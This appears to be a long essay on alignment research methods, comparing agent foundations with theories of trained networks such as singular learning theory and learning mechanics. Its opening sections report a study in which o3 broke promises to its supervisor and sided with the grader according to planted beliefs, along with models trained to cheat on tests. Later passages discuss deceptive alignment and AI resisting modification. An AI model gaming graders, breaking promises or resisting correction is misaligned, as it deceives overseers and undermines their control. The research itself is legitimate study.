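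Randomizing the coin's position eventually corrects an agent that only moves right, because moving right stops earning reward. More varied training doesn't correct a reward-seeker this way. In each new environment, the reward-seeker works out what earns reward and does that, so it scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend. The two models behave differently only when the grader is absent or wrong.

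Asking the model is unreliable, and so is describing a grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by training them further on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, written as if an invented fact were true. One set described a grader that gives higher scores to Python code with double quotation marks.

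In early experiments this was not enough, because models drew conclusions from one authority's preferences about another's. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the final design always sets two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use f, the measure is

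Δ = ln(R₁ ÷ (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ ÷ (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Δ, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run when the grader was one of the two authorities and changed comparatively little otherwise. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

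One test concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the later one. The later model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. The rates are harder to interpret than the gap between them, because documents that discuss honesty seem to make a model more honest whichever behavior the grader prefers. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's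 preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is the best measurement so far of something like a goal in a large model, because it involves changing a belief and observing what the model does about it. It applies only to the kinds of task that Højmark and colleagues tested. The rise during training may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it means that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to predict reward-seeking.

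### Why a trait spreads during training

Measuring a trait at several points in one training run shows that it has spread, but not why, or whether it will spread in the next model. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research, which ran the o3 study with OpenAI, gave this limitation as its reason for moving from testing current models to studying how training shapes future ones. In December, Apollo published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

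The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, shows the basic mathematics of selection on traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper from November, applies it to the training of language models. Let s be a response's score for some trait, such as 1 if it reasons about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average of s over the model's responses, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Then

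change in T = Cov(ω, s)

The proof starts from the fact that the new average of s is the old average of ω × s. The new probabilities still add up to one, so the old average of ω is 1. Subtracting the old average of s from the new one therefore leaves the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader. These succeed 80 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, so the overall success rate is 53 percent. If a training step scales each response's probability in proportion to its success rate, ω is 0.8 ÷ 0.53 = 1.51 for responses with the trait. The trait's share rises to 15.1 percent after one step and 22.1 percent after two.

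The covariance is the same whether the trait causes the success or only accompanies it. If responses that mention the grader succeed only because they also use a better algorithm, the mentions spread just as fast. Biologists call this hitchhiking. In the paper's toy model, the rewards follow the same path in every version while the trait spreads differently, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know which traits were spreading.

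The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. Checking that its two sides agree tests the arithmetic, not a theory of training. To predict anything, researchers also need to know what ω will be in future steps, which requires assumptions about how training works.

One such prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. To see why in a simplified case, suppose training consists of a million attempts, divided equally among some number of environments. At the start, the model uses a method specific to the environment in 1 percent of attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.01 percent. Both work equally well.

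| Number of environments | Early uses of each specific method | Early uses of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Each successful use makes a strategy more common. With one environment, the specific method gets far more reinforcement than reasoning about the grader. With 1,000 environments, each specific method gets a tenth as much as grader reasoning, which training reinforces in all of them. If grader reasoning were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as many environments for the two to get equal reinforcement. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, greater variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

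The calculation assumes that when reasoning about the grader is reinforced in one environment, the model also does it in the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made this assumption explicit. Without it, grader reasoning is a separate habit in each environment and has no advantage. The commenter also pointed out that strategies can improve at different rates. Reasoning about reward may start out ineffective and still become dominant, because it helps the model find better strategies. Starting frequencies also matter, since strategies the model uses more often at the start get more reinforcement. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this effect, which would give developers a reason to work on a model's habits before reinforcement learning begins.

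Apollo Research reports that it verified the decomposition on a range of training pipelines and models. The o3 results fit the prediction about variety but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single run without changing the number of environments. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with equal computing power on different numbers of environments and compare Δ at the end.

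### Reflection, successors and copies

In all of this work, training changes the agent from outside, whereas MIRI's questions concerned agents that take part in the change by modifying themselves, building successors or reasoning about copies of themselves.

A reward-seeker can already raise the first of these questions. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may be deceptively aligned, with a different goal behind its good behavior. If two such models give the same responses, they have the same ω, s and Δ. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an argument for expecting the first kind. The second kind needs extra reasoning to check whether pleasing the grader still serves its real goal, and the model may lose that reasoning if training never uses it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and a model that sometimes has reason to check would keep using the reasoning.

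An agent's behavior in training may also not determine what goal it would give a successor. If the mouse in the second phase could choose the goal of a more capable successor, it might choose the corner, the cheese or some mixture of the two. Its regret and its λ describe only its current policy, so neither determines that choice.

Copies cause a different problem, because the theory assumes a fixed environment. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot. If an agent cooperates with probability p and its opponent independently does so with probability q, the agent's average score is

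1 + 2q − p

Training that treats the opponent as part of the environment holds q fixed, so the score falls as p rises, and the agent learns to defect. If the opponent is an exact copy, q always equals p and the score is 1 + p, so training that takes this into account teaches the agent to cooperate. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the copy counts as part of the agent or part of its environment.

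This gap may mean that these questions still need the older theory. A theory of training can predict what either procedure will produce, but it doesn't determine which one is right for an agent that meets its copies. Training data is also unlikely to contain the events that matter most, such as handing control to a much more capable successor. Every prediction so far has needed researchers to name the candidate goals in advance, such as reaching the coin or moving right, reaching the corner or the cheese, and pleasing the grader or the users. Finding the right candidates is most of the work of deciding whether to trust a successor.

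The other reading is that researchers will restate the questions as experiments once they can measure learned goals. Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work for other dispositions. Researchers could, for example, teach one copy of a model that the next round of training will preserve its preferences and another that it will change them, and then measure whether the second copy behaves differently to prevent the change. Some of the older theory may also become easier to apply to networks. Levine describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by running the opponent's code instead of proving theorems about it. A network can run a copy of another network even though it can't prove theorems about it. Levine's programs occasionally act without running the opponent's code, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever. If each does this 5 percent of the time, a chain ends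 after an average of 19 simulations.

The second reading is more convincing for questions about what trained agents do, such as whether they resist modification. Experiments can answer those questions without a general theory of reflection, at least for agents that researchers can still test and retrain. The reading is less convincing for choosing the standard that agents should meet. An experiment could show that a model cooperates with its copies and would pass its goals on to a successor unchanged, but whether developers should want either depends on what the copies might agree on and whether the goals were right to begin with.

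## Theorems and tested predictions as standards of success

Alignment theorists now study networks they can run, but their standard of success has only partly shifted from proving theorems to making predictions that experiments confirm. MIRI's researchers always wanted more than theorems, and many people who study trained networks still want proofs. Learning theorists did change their standard in roughly this way, after an experiment in 2016 discredited a whole class of theorems as explanations.

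### Clear concepts as a result

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI liked to call alignment "more of a math problem" than a programming problem. But mathematicians can't prove anything about an agent until they define what an agent is, and for MIRI's hardest problems nobody had good definitions. MIRI later called the search for such definitions "deconfusion", by which it meant making concepts clear enough to reason with.

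By this standard, the puzzle of the agent that takes $5 instead of $10 was a useful result, though it is neither a theorem about real systems nor a forecast. It showed that nobody had a clear account of what "if I took the $10" means for an agent that knows its own code. But feeling less confused is poor evidence of being right, and a concept can be clear and consistent yet irrelevant. Shannon's game tree was a real advance because people could use it to write chess programs.

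Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tries to understand agents, a real phenomenon, almost entirely with mathematics, and is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair describes this kind of work as neither science nor mathematics, since scientists look for a theory that explains what they observe and predicts what they haven't yet observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real.

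### Whether experiments on present models matter

Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help, for four reasons:

- Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous.
- Existing models don't show the phenomenon that Altair wants to understand.
- Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. They lack understanding, not data.
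- Agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what the system is made of. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

The longest reply to the essay disputes all of this. It argues that humans and current AI models are both somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and that people can experiment on the models cheaply. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. The commenter also thinks Altair lacks crucial data on how far the systems people want to align behave like agents at all. Computation may be a bad guide, in the commenter's view, because few intuitive ideas turn out to have such a neat definition, and people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest.

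Another commenter defended Altair with examples from the history of science, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Most experiments also lead nowhere, so the value of the successes matters as well as their rarity. The critic answered that ideas like Einstein's and Schrödinger's became reliable only because scientists later tested and corrected them. Turing's work is an awkward example for both sides. Altair presents it as an attempt to make better computers possible, but other readers pointed out that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert.

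Altair's own answer is more modest than the essay. Altair uses "experiments" to mean things like training networks, not all ways of checking ideas against reality, and constantly worries about whether the assumptions match the world. The aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, there was no such theory to test, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

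This answer no longer claims that experiments are irrelevant, only that it is too early for them. That is easier to defend, but the critic's question about how far real systems behave like agents has to be answered before the theory is finished, because it determines whether the theory describes anything real. Altair's third reason is also weaker than it looks. Knowing the rules of training doesn't tell anyone what a network will learn unless someone can work out what follows from them, and training the network is a way of doing that.

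The older theory has led to at least one prediction about networks. A commenter on the essay predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, on sequences drawn from the kind of mixture AIXI relies on, which gives simpler programs more weight. They did, though the commenter describes the connection to theory as very loose.

### The call for empirical grounding

People who like the questions of agent foundations but distrust its methods often ask for more "empirical grounding". The LessWrong writer Fernand0 argues in *Bunk in AF* (2026) that this compromise is unstable and that only two positions make sense. If a self-contained theory of agency is possible, it doesn't need experiments, just as the theory of computation doesn't need physical computers. If it isn't possible, the field doesn't really exist, and researchers should experiment on whatever is left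 once they drop the idea of such a theory.

Fernand0 imagines Alice, who holds the first view, and Bob, who holds the second. They agree, for opposite reasons, that agent foundations contains a lot of bunk and that some of it would be more valuable as empirical research. Alice expects failures in a young field and would move the empirical parts out of it. Bob thinks the field itself is the mistake and would rescue those parts by turning them into something else. Neither wants an empirical version of agent foundations.

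The argument works for the validity of theorems, which no experiment can change, but less well for the choice of definitions. Alice has to decide which of several definitions of an agent to develop, and evidence about real systems is relevant to that decision even if it appears in none of her proofs. Fernand0 can reply that such evidence lies outside the field, but then the disagreement is about where the field ends, and anyone who wants to use the theory for alignment needs the work both inside and outside it. Nobody knows yet whether Alice or Bob is right, which is a good reason to check the definitions against real systems in the meantime.

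### The random-label experiment

Learning theorists came to value predictions for a different reason. For decades their main results were generalization bounds, which are theorems that limit how much worse a learner does on new examples than on its training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a typical bound is

test error ≤ training error + √(d/n)

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how rich a set of functions the learner can choose from. For neural networks, the standard measures grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 4.5. An error rate can't be higher than 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

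By 2015 theorists were looking for a better measure than d, such as the overall size of the parameters, that would show networks to be simpler than they seemed. Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors then ran an experiment that LawrenceC, another LessWrong writer, explains in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. Zhang's team trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still reached almost zero training error, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the correct labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

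The damage to the bounds follows in three steps:

1. With random labels, a network gets nearly 100 percent of the training pictures right but only about 10 percent of new ones, because there are ten classes and nothing to learn. The gap is 90 percentage points.
2. Suppose a bound depends only on the network's design, the training method and the number of examples. It then gives the same limit whatever the labels are. To be true for random labels, it must allow a gap of 90 points.
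3. With the correct labels, the same bound guarantees an accuracy of only about 10 percent, which is what guessing would achieve. Real networks do far better.

The networks generalized fairly well without regularization, which means training techniques that discourage complicated solutions. On ImageNet, they could still memorize much of the random data even with regularization. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), an updated version of the paper, concludes that neither the model family nor regularization explains why large networks generalize. *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) says that training performance could tell us "nothing at all" about test performance.

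The theorems were true, but they covered the worst case, and networks trained on real data are not the worst case. Theorists then tried bounds that also depend on the data, but LawrenceC's sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes a 2019 paper as a second devastating blow. Singular learning theory avoids the three-step argument because its learning coefficient depends on the data as well as the network. The theory can therefore give different results for real and random labels, though that doesn't make it right.

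### Learning mechanics

The clearest statement of the newer standard comes from 14 researchers, most of them at universities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", because like physics it would describe motion under forces, in this case the motion of parameters during training. It would predict overall quantities and not every parameter, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. They make seven demands of it:

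- It should start from a basic description of how networks train and explain any further assumptions from there.
- It should make exact quantitative statements.
- Simple, repeatable experiments should confirm its claims.
- It should cover training, internal representations and final parameters in a single picture.
- It should be intuitive, with insight valued above technical difficulty.
- It should be useful to engineers, for example by reducing trial and error, and provide foundations for safety work.
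- It should be explicit about where it stops working.

A theorem could help with several of these, but none requires one. A good approximation that experiments confirm would count as a success.

One of their best examples concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Along such a direction u, the loss near a minimum looks like ½μu², where μ is the curvature, so its slope is μu. A step of gradient descent with step size η (the learning rate) therefore changes u to

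u − ημu = (1 − ημ)u

If μ is less than 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 1, and u shrinks toward the minimum. If μ is greater than 2/η, every step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, and a curvature of 21 gives −1.1.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the examples at every step, and tried several learning rates η. Each time the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above, while the networks went on learning. Given the limit of 2/η, one would have expected the sharpness to stay below it or training to diverge.

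Damian and colleagues explained why in 2022. The loss isn't exactly quadratic, and the growing oscillations push the parameters toward places where it curves less. A toy loss with two parameters, ½su², shows the effect. Here s is the curvature along u, and training adjusts it too. The slope with respect to s is ½u², so each step lowers s by ½ηu². Suppose η is 0.1 and s starts at 21, just above the limit:

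| Step | Curvature s | Position u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20.6 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 19.2 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

The oscillation grows until s falls below 20 and then dies down. In a real network the sharpness also tends to rise during training, so it keeps returning to the limit and stays close to it. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues used this idea to model the whole path of training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and the model closely matched the paths of realistic networks. Nobody yet has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and the account doesn't yet fully cover training on small random batches.

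### Predictions, fits and interventions

The formula 2/η initially described a plateau that Cohen and colleagues had already observed. But it has no adjustable constants, so it now predicts the height of the plateau for any new network trained in the same way. For example, halving the learning rate should double the height. Because such a prediction can fail, its success is evidence for the formula.

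Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, have adjustable constants. Suppose the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 when computing power increases tenfold. A power law through these two points predicts 3.24 after the next tenfold increase. If the loss does fall to 3.24, researchers have made a real prediction, but they have confirmed only that the curve continues. Calculating the law's exponent from the data and the network's design would be a far harder test, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably.

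Other theories have succeeded by being useful. Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks worked out how to adjust the starting parameters and learning rates as networks get wider, so that the best base learning rate stays almost the same. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the result on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the infinite-width theory doesn't fully account for how well this works at ordinary widths. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Similarly, in Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses, "almost equal" sequences moved networks toward the intended rule, but λ changed in a way they had not predicted.

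Researchers also risk choosing predictions because they are easy. In a comment under the essay on the random-label paper, LawrenceC complains that learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far "as to be uninteresting". LawrenceC wants a new theory to have either an insight comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, or interesting empirical results that give people reason to trust it, and credits singular learning theory with several insights of the first kind. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* softens this criticism, because LawrenceC found parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks much more interesting than expected. The complaint still partly applies to alignment, where an exact prediction of sharpness is less useful than a rough prediction of whether a model will deceive its users.

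### From today's models to stronger ones

The sharpness limit follows from the rule for updating parameters, so it applies to any network trained by that rule, whatever the network's ability. Few results about behavior are derived so directly. Simon and colleagues compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology. They place a model's goals and personality under psychology, and they describe learning mechanics as the approach farthest from psychology.

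There are reasons to expect some results to carry over to larger models. Many theorists suspect that practical networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. If so, theories of the infinite case should become more accurate as models grow. There is also evidence that networks with different designs and training data develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases with size and performance. The apparent strength of this trend depends on how researchers measure similarity. But a stronger model usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. It may also be trained on new kinds of data and with much more reinforcement learning.

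Soares's sharp left turn hypothesis shows why a passed test can be uninformative. Suppose one theory predicts that alignment training will keep working at every level of ability, and another predicts that it will fail beyond a level no model has reached. Both might give today's models a 95 percent chance of passing some test of good behavior. If the models pass, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between the theories by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, so the odds do not change. To tell the theories apart, researchers need a question about present models for which the theories predict different answers, such as whether a network's goals become less stable as its skills improve.

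Researchers can also use each generation of models to test predictions based on the one before. If they repeatedly write down predictions from smaller models before training a larger one, they build a record across a range of abilities. This would be much better evidence than explaining each model afterwards. Still, the record can't include the first model able to do something none of its predecessors could, such as disable the people monitoring it. Results don't always carry over even between existing models. For instance, the rise in reward-seeking during o3's training did not show up in Olmo 3.

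### The proofs that alignment researchers still want

Some researchers who study networks still want guarantees, so predictions have not simply replaced theorems as the standard. The founders of Resolution, who include pioneers of singular learning theory in alignment, write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". One of their aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior if quantities such as training time and data are large enough.

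They plan to prove this under assumptions about training, and then to bring alignment practice as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for neural networks. One procedure they study is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Theorists might prove that the best strategies in this game are safe, but the proof wouldn't help if training never reached those strategies. Resolution therefore needs learning theory and experiments to find out which strategies training does reach.

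An asymptotic guarantee also does not establish how much data is enough. Suppose the chance of unsafe behavior after n examples is 1/n under one procedure and 1/ln n under another. Both go to zero as n grows, but after a million examples the first is one in a million and the second is still about 7 percent. After a trillion examples, the second has only fallen to about 4 percent.

AISI also has a mixed standard. In its learning theory agenda, it asks for both indicators that predict failures and impossibility results. Experiments can't prove impossibility, because no number of failed attempts shows that something can't be done. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines alignment as closing the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a model learns from, and proposes to reduce the problem to generalization. It attributes part of the difficulty of alignment to the lack of a general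 theory with useful guarantees. The random-label experiment is a warning for this project, because a guarantee that ignores the data could be true but uninformative.

Most of the eight problems on Levine's list also call for a proof or an exact formula, but several call for theorems about what training will produce. One concerns networks that learn a group's multiplication table. Researchers currently inspect such a network after training to find out which patterns of symmetry it uses. Levine asks for the probability of each pattern, given the network's width and training settings, and notes that such a theorem would have to explain the published tables of what trained networks learned. A theorem of this kind would also be a prediction, and an experiment could show that its assumptions don't fit real training.

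### What a theorem is worth when AI systems write proofs

A hard theorem used to be good evidence that somebody understood a subject, because proofs were difficult to find, but we can no longer safely infer this. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, for example on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It also stresses that mathematical results differ in significance and relies on mathematicians to judge which problems matter.

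In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether the problems were still open, well posed and relevant to safety. While checking, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the theorem behind FairBots with limited searches. Critch corrected one of the theorem's conditions, and the proof checker Lean has since verified a version of the theorem. AI systems are therefore making the theorems of agent foundations both more numerous and more reliable.

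A proof checker doesn't check whether a theorem is about the right thing. Levine imagines a tool that gives a mathematician a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one intended. Something similar happens in practice. In a project listed by the University of Washington, one mathematician supervised an AI-written formal proof for ten days, at a cost of $200, without writing any code. The project's report includes "hypothesis creep" and definitions that didn't match their intended meaning among the AI's failures, and describes human review of the main definitions and theorem statements as critical.

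Alignment theorists often don't know what their definitions are supposed to mean, whereas somebody in that project did. For example, they would like to define a corrigible AI, which is roughly one that lets people correct it. A commenter on Altair's essay observes that an empty Python terminal already seems to qualify, since it does whatever its user types. The definition is clearly missing something, but it is hard to say what. An AI system could easily prove that the terminal meets a simple definition of corrigibility, but this correct proof wouldn't bring anyone closer to a safe AI. Manifund's funding proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* describes theoretical AI safety as lacking good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics in general.

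Proofs that take little effort can still help with this, because one way to test a definition is to work out what follows from it. The proposed measure of complexity at a saddle point looked reasonable until a calculation with two parameters showed that it fell where it should have risen. If AI systems can work out such consequences quickly, theorists can try many more definitions and discard those that lead to absurd results. Experiments are then needed to test whether a surviving definition describes real networks.

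## One research program or two, and who uses the name agent foundations

Alignment theorists who want clear concepts and those who want confirmed predictions could belong to one research program, just as theoretical and experimental physicists belong to one science despite judging their work by different standards. Whether they do depends on what each group is committed to. Some people suspect that the newer work has borrowed the name "agent foundations" without continuing the tradition, and the way to check this is to see which name the newer papers use.

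In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell research programs apart. A program has a core of commitments that its members don't give up and a "protective belt" of hypotheses that they revise when a prediction fails. Newton's laws were the core of Newtonian astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Astronomers also proposed an unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity. Lakatos called a program progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

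### The two cores

Neither group of alignment theorists has published a list of commitments it would never give up, so one has to infer them from what each group keeps when something goes wrong.

The core of agent foundations seems to be that a general theory of agents is possible, however they are built, and that aligning a superintelligence requires one. Particular models of an agent belong to the protective belt, which can change while the core stays. Demski and Garrabrant gave up AIXI's picture of an agent outside its world, but they concluded only that the search for a theory of agency needed better concepts.

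Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start from a different commitment, that training data shapes the structure inside a network and this structure determines how the network generalizes. The more specific claims of singular learning theory belong to the protective belt. When some networks in the ridge regression experiment never switched to memorizing, every explanation Carroll and colleagues considered left the core intact, just as positing Neptune left Newton's laws intact. Timaeus treated even phase transitions as open to revision, acknowledging at its launch that nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

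By this test there are two programs, but they don't have to conflict. A theorist can believe both that there are general truths about agents and that data shapes the structure of networks. Newton's and Einstein's laws of gravity, by contrast, can't both be exactly true.

The newer program does better by Lakatos's measure of progress, since Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses confirmed a surprising prediction. But Lakatos urged critics to be lenient with young programs and didn't specify how long a program counts as young. Altair thinks agent foundations needs a few more years before it has a theory to test, while its critics can point out that MIRI published its agenda in 2014.

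### Five points of comparison

| | Agent foundations | Theory of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Agents of any construction, including ones nobody has built | Neural networks trained by gradient descent |
| Typical questions | How can an agent reason about a world that contains it? When should it trust its successor? | Which solutions does training find, in what order, and how do they behave on new inputs? |
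| Methods | Definitions, thought experiments and proofs | Statistics, geometry, measurements on networks and changes to training data |
| Standard of success | A concept clear enough to reason with, or a theorem that uses it | A prediction about networks that could have failed |
| Usual name | Agent foundations | Singular learning theory, developmental interpretability, computational mechanics or learning mechanics |

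The sharpest difference is in the object of study. When Daniel Filan introduced singular learning theory on the alignment podcast AXRP (2024), his opening questions were what sorts of models deep learning produces and what the learning dynamics are. One can answer both questions for a network that classifies photographs and has no goals.

Methods and standards differ less than the table suggests. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave rather than to build anything like a provably safe AI. Many network theorists would describe their own proofs the same way. But Timaeus, in its review of 2024, presents the stages it found in small language models as confirmation of a hypothesis it had already published, and Altair has no comparable result.

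### What the authors call their work

The suspicion about the name is mostly wrong. Timaeus called its work singular learning theory and developmental interpretability from the beginning. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure emerges in a network during training. Two years later, in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) presented singular learning theory as a science of learning machines, the counterpart of the science that made steam engines safer.

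Outsiders also keep the two apart. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts the field by research agenda, lists agent foundations as one of nine entries under *Theory*. It puts singular learning theory under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, which it groups with other attempts to look inside networks. This is only moderate evidence, because Arb Research says its reviewers specialize in almost none of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry. Separate entries also don't imply separate programs, since the review gives separate entries to tiling agents (agents that build successors they can trust) and to corrigibility, both of which MIRI's researchers regard as part of their own tradition. Separate headings are a stronger sign.

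LessWrong's *Agent foundations* tag describes its subject as fundamental confusions about intelligent agents and takes most of its examples from *Embedded Agency*. None of the first hundred titles listed mentions Timaeus or singular learning theory. But the list includes an explainer on computational mechanics, the theory behind the belief-state experiments. It also includes a post called "Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?" Solomonoff induction is the ideal prediction method that AIXI uses.

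Iliad's conferences bring both groups together but keep the names separate. In 2024 Iliad announced a conference on alignment "with a mathematical focus" for more than 100people. It had separate tracks for singular learning theory (led by Hoogland), computational mechanics, and agent foundations. Iliad described agent foundations as using decision theory, logic, game theory and other tools to understand how agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire. For the third conference, in August 2026, Iliad expected 150 to 200 people and still listed the three topics separately.

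Iliad also runs a smaller series that does use the name. For the March 2026 meeting, with about 35 participants, Iliad listed "Learning Theory" among the topics, which could include the theory of networks. The previous year's program, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, listed infra-Bayesian learning theory, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe their world, but not singular learning theory or loss landscapes.

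### The 2023 dialogue and the search for a broader name

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a dialogue between mattmacdermott, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, uses the name most broadly. They define agent foundations as conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behavior and alignment, and say this is broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work based on decision theory and logic. Singular learning theory could fit this definition, since a theory of how networks generalize is formal work on intelligent behavior.

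Gietelink Oldenziel then asks whether the field in this broad sense needs a new name and whether the old one is "cursed". The suggestions include "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics". Nobody pursues the question, and the conversation moves on to how to attract researchers. Later mattmacdermott wonders whether "alignment theory" would be a better focus than agency, because academics could then choose their own approach to the problem. Ammann wants the field to be broad in its methods but narrow in its leading questions. By that standard, network theorists belong in the field if they are trying to answer questions about agency, even though they use different mathematics.

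The participants knew about the newer work. Gietelink Oldenziel had helped announce Timaeus less than six weeks earlier, and mattmacdermott mentions Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory as an example of how an academic from a related area can come into alignment. But none of them describes singular learning theory as agent foundations.

*Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* also proposes a common name for several research approaches, "Foundations of Intelligent Systems". It rejects "agent foundations" because the systems that shape humanity's long-term future may not be agents.

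A few people come close to calling network theory "agent foundations". The commenter who predicted that language models would do well on sequences from AIXI's mixture of programs attributed the idea to "a type of 'agent foundations' or at least 'learning foundations' intuition". In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, someone praised computational mechanics, singular learning theory, game theory for several agents, and causal theories of agency. A defender of agent foundations replied that at least the game theory and the causal theories belong to agent foundations, and credited the whole list partly to "mainstream learning theory".

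In these cases, as in the posts on LessWrong's list, the hypothesis comes from an ideal reasoner, such as Solomonoff induction or an observer with perfect belief states. People are most willing to use the name agent foundations for work on networks of this kind, and they rarely use it for work that starts from the loss landscape.

### Resolution

In 2026 the two groups began working for the same employer, Resolution. Of its seven founders, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. In their launch post, the founders said they planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

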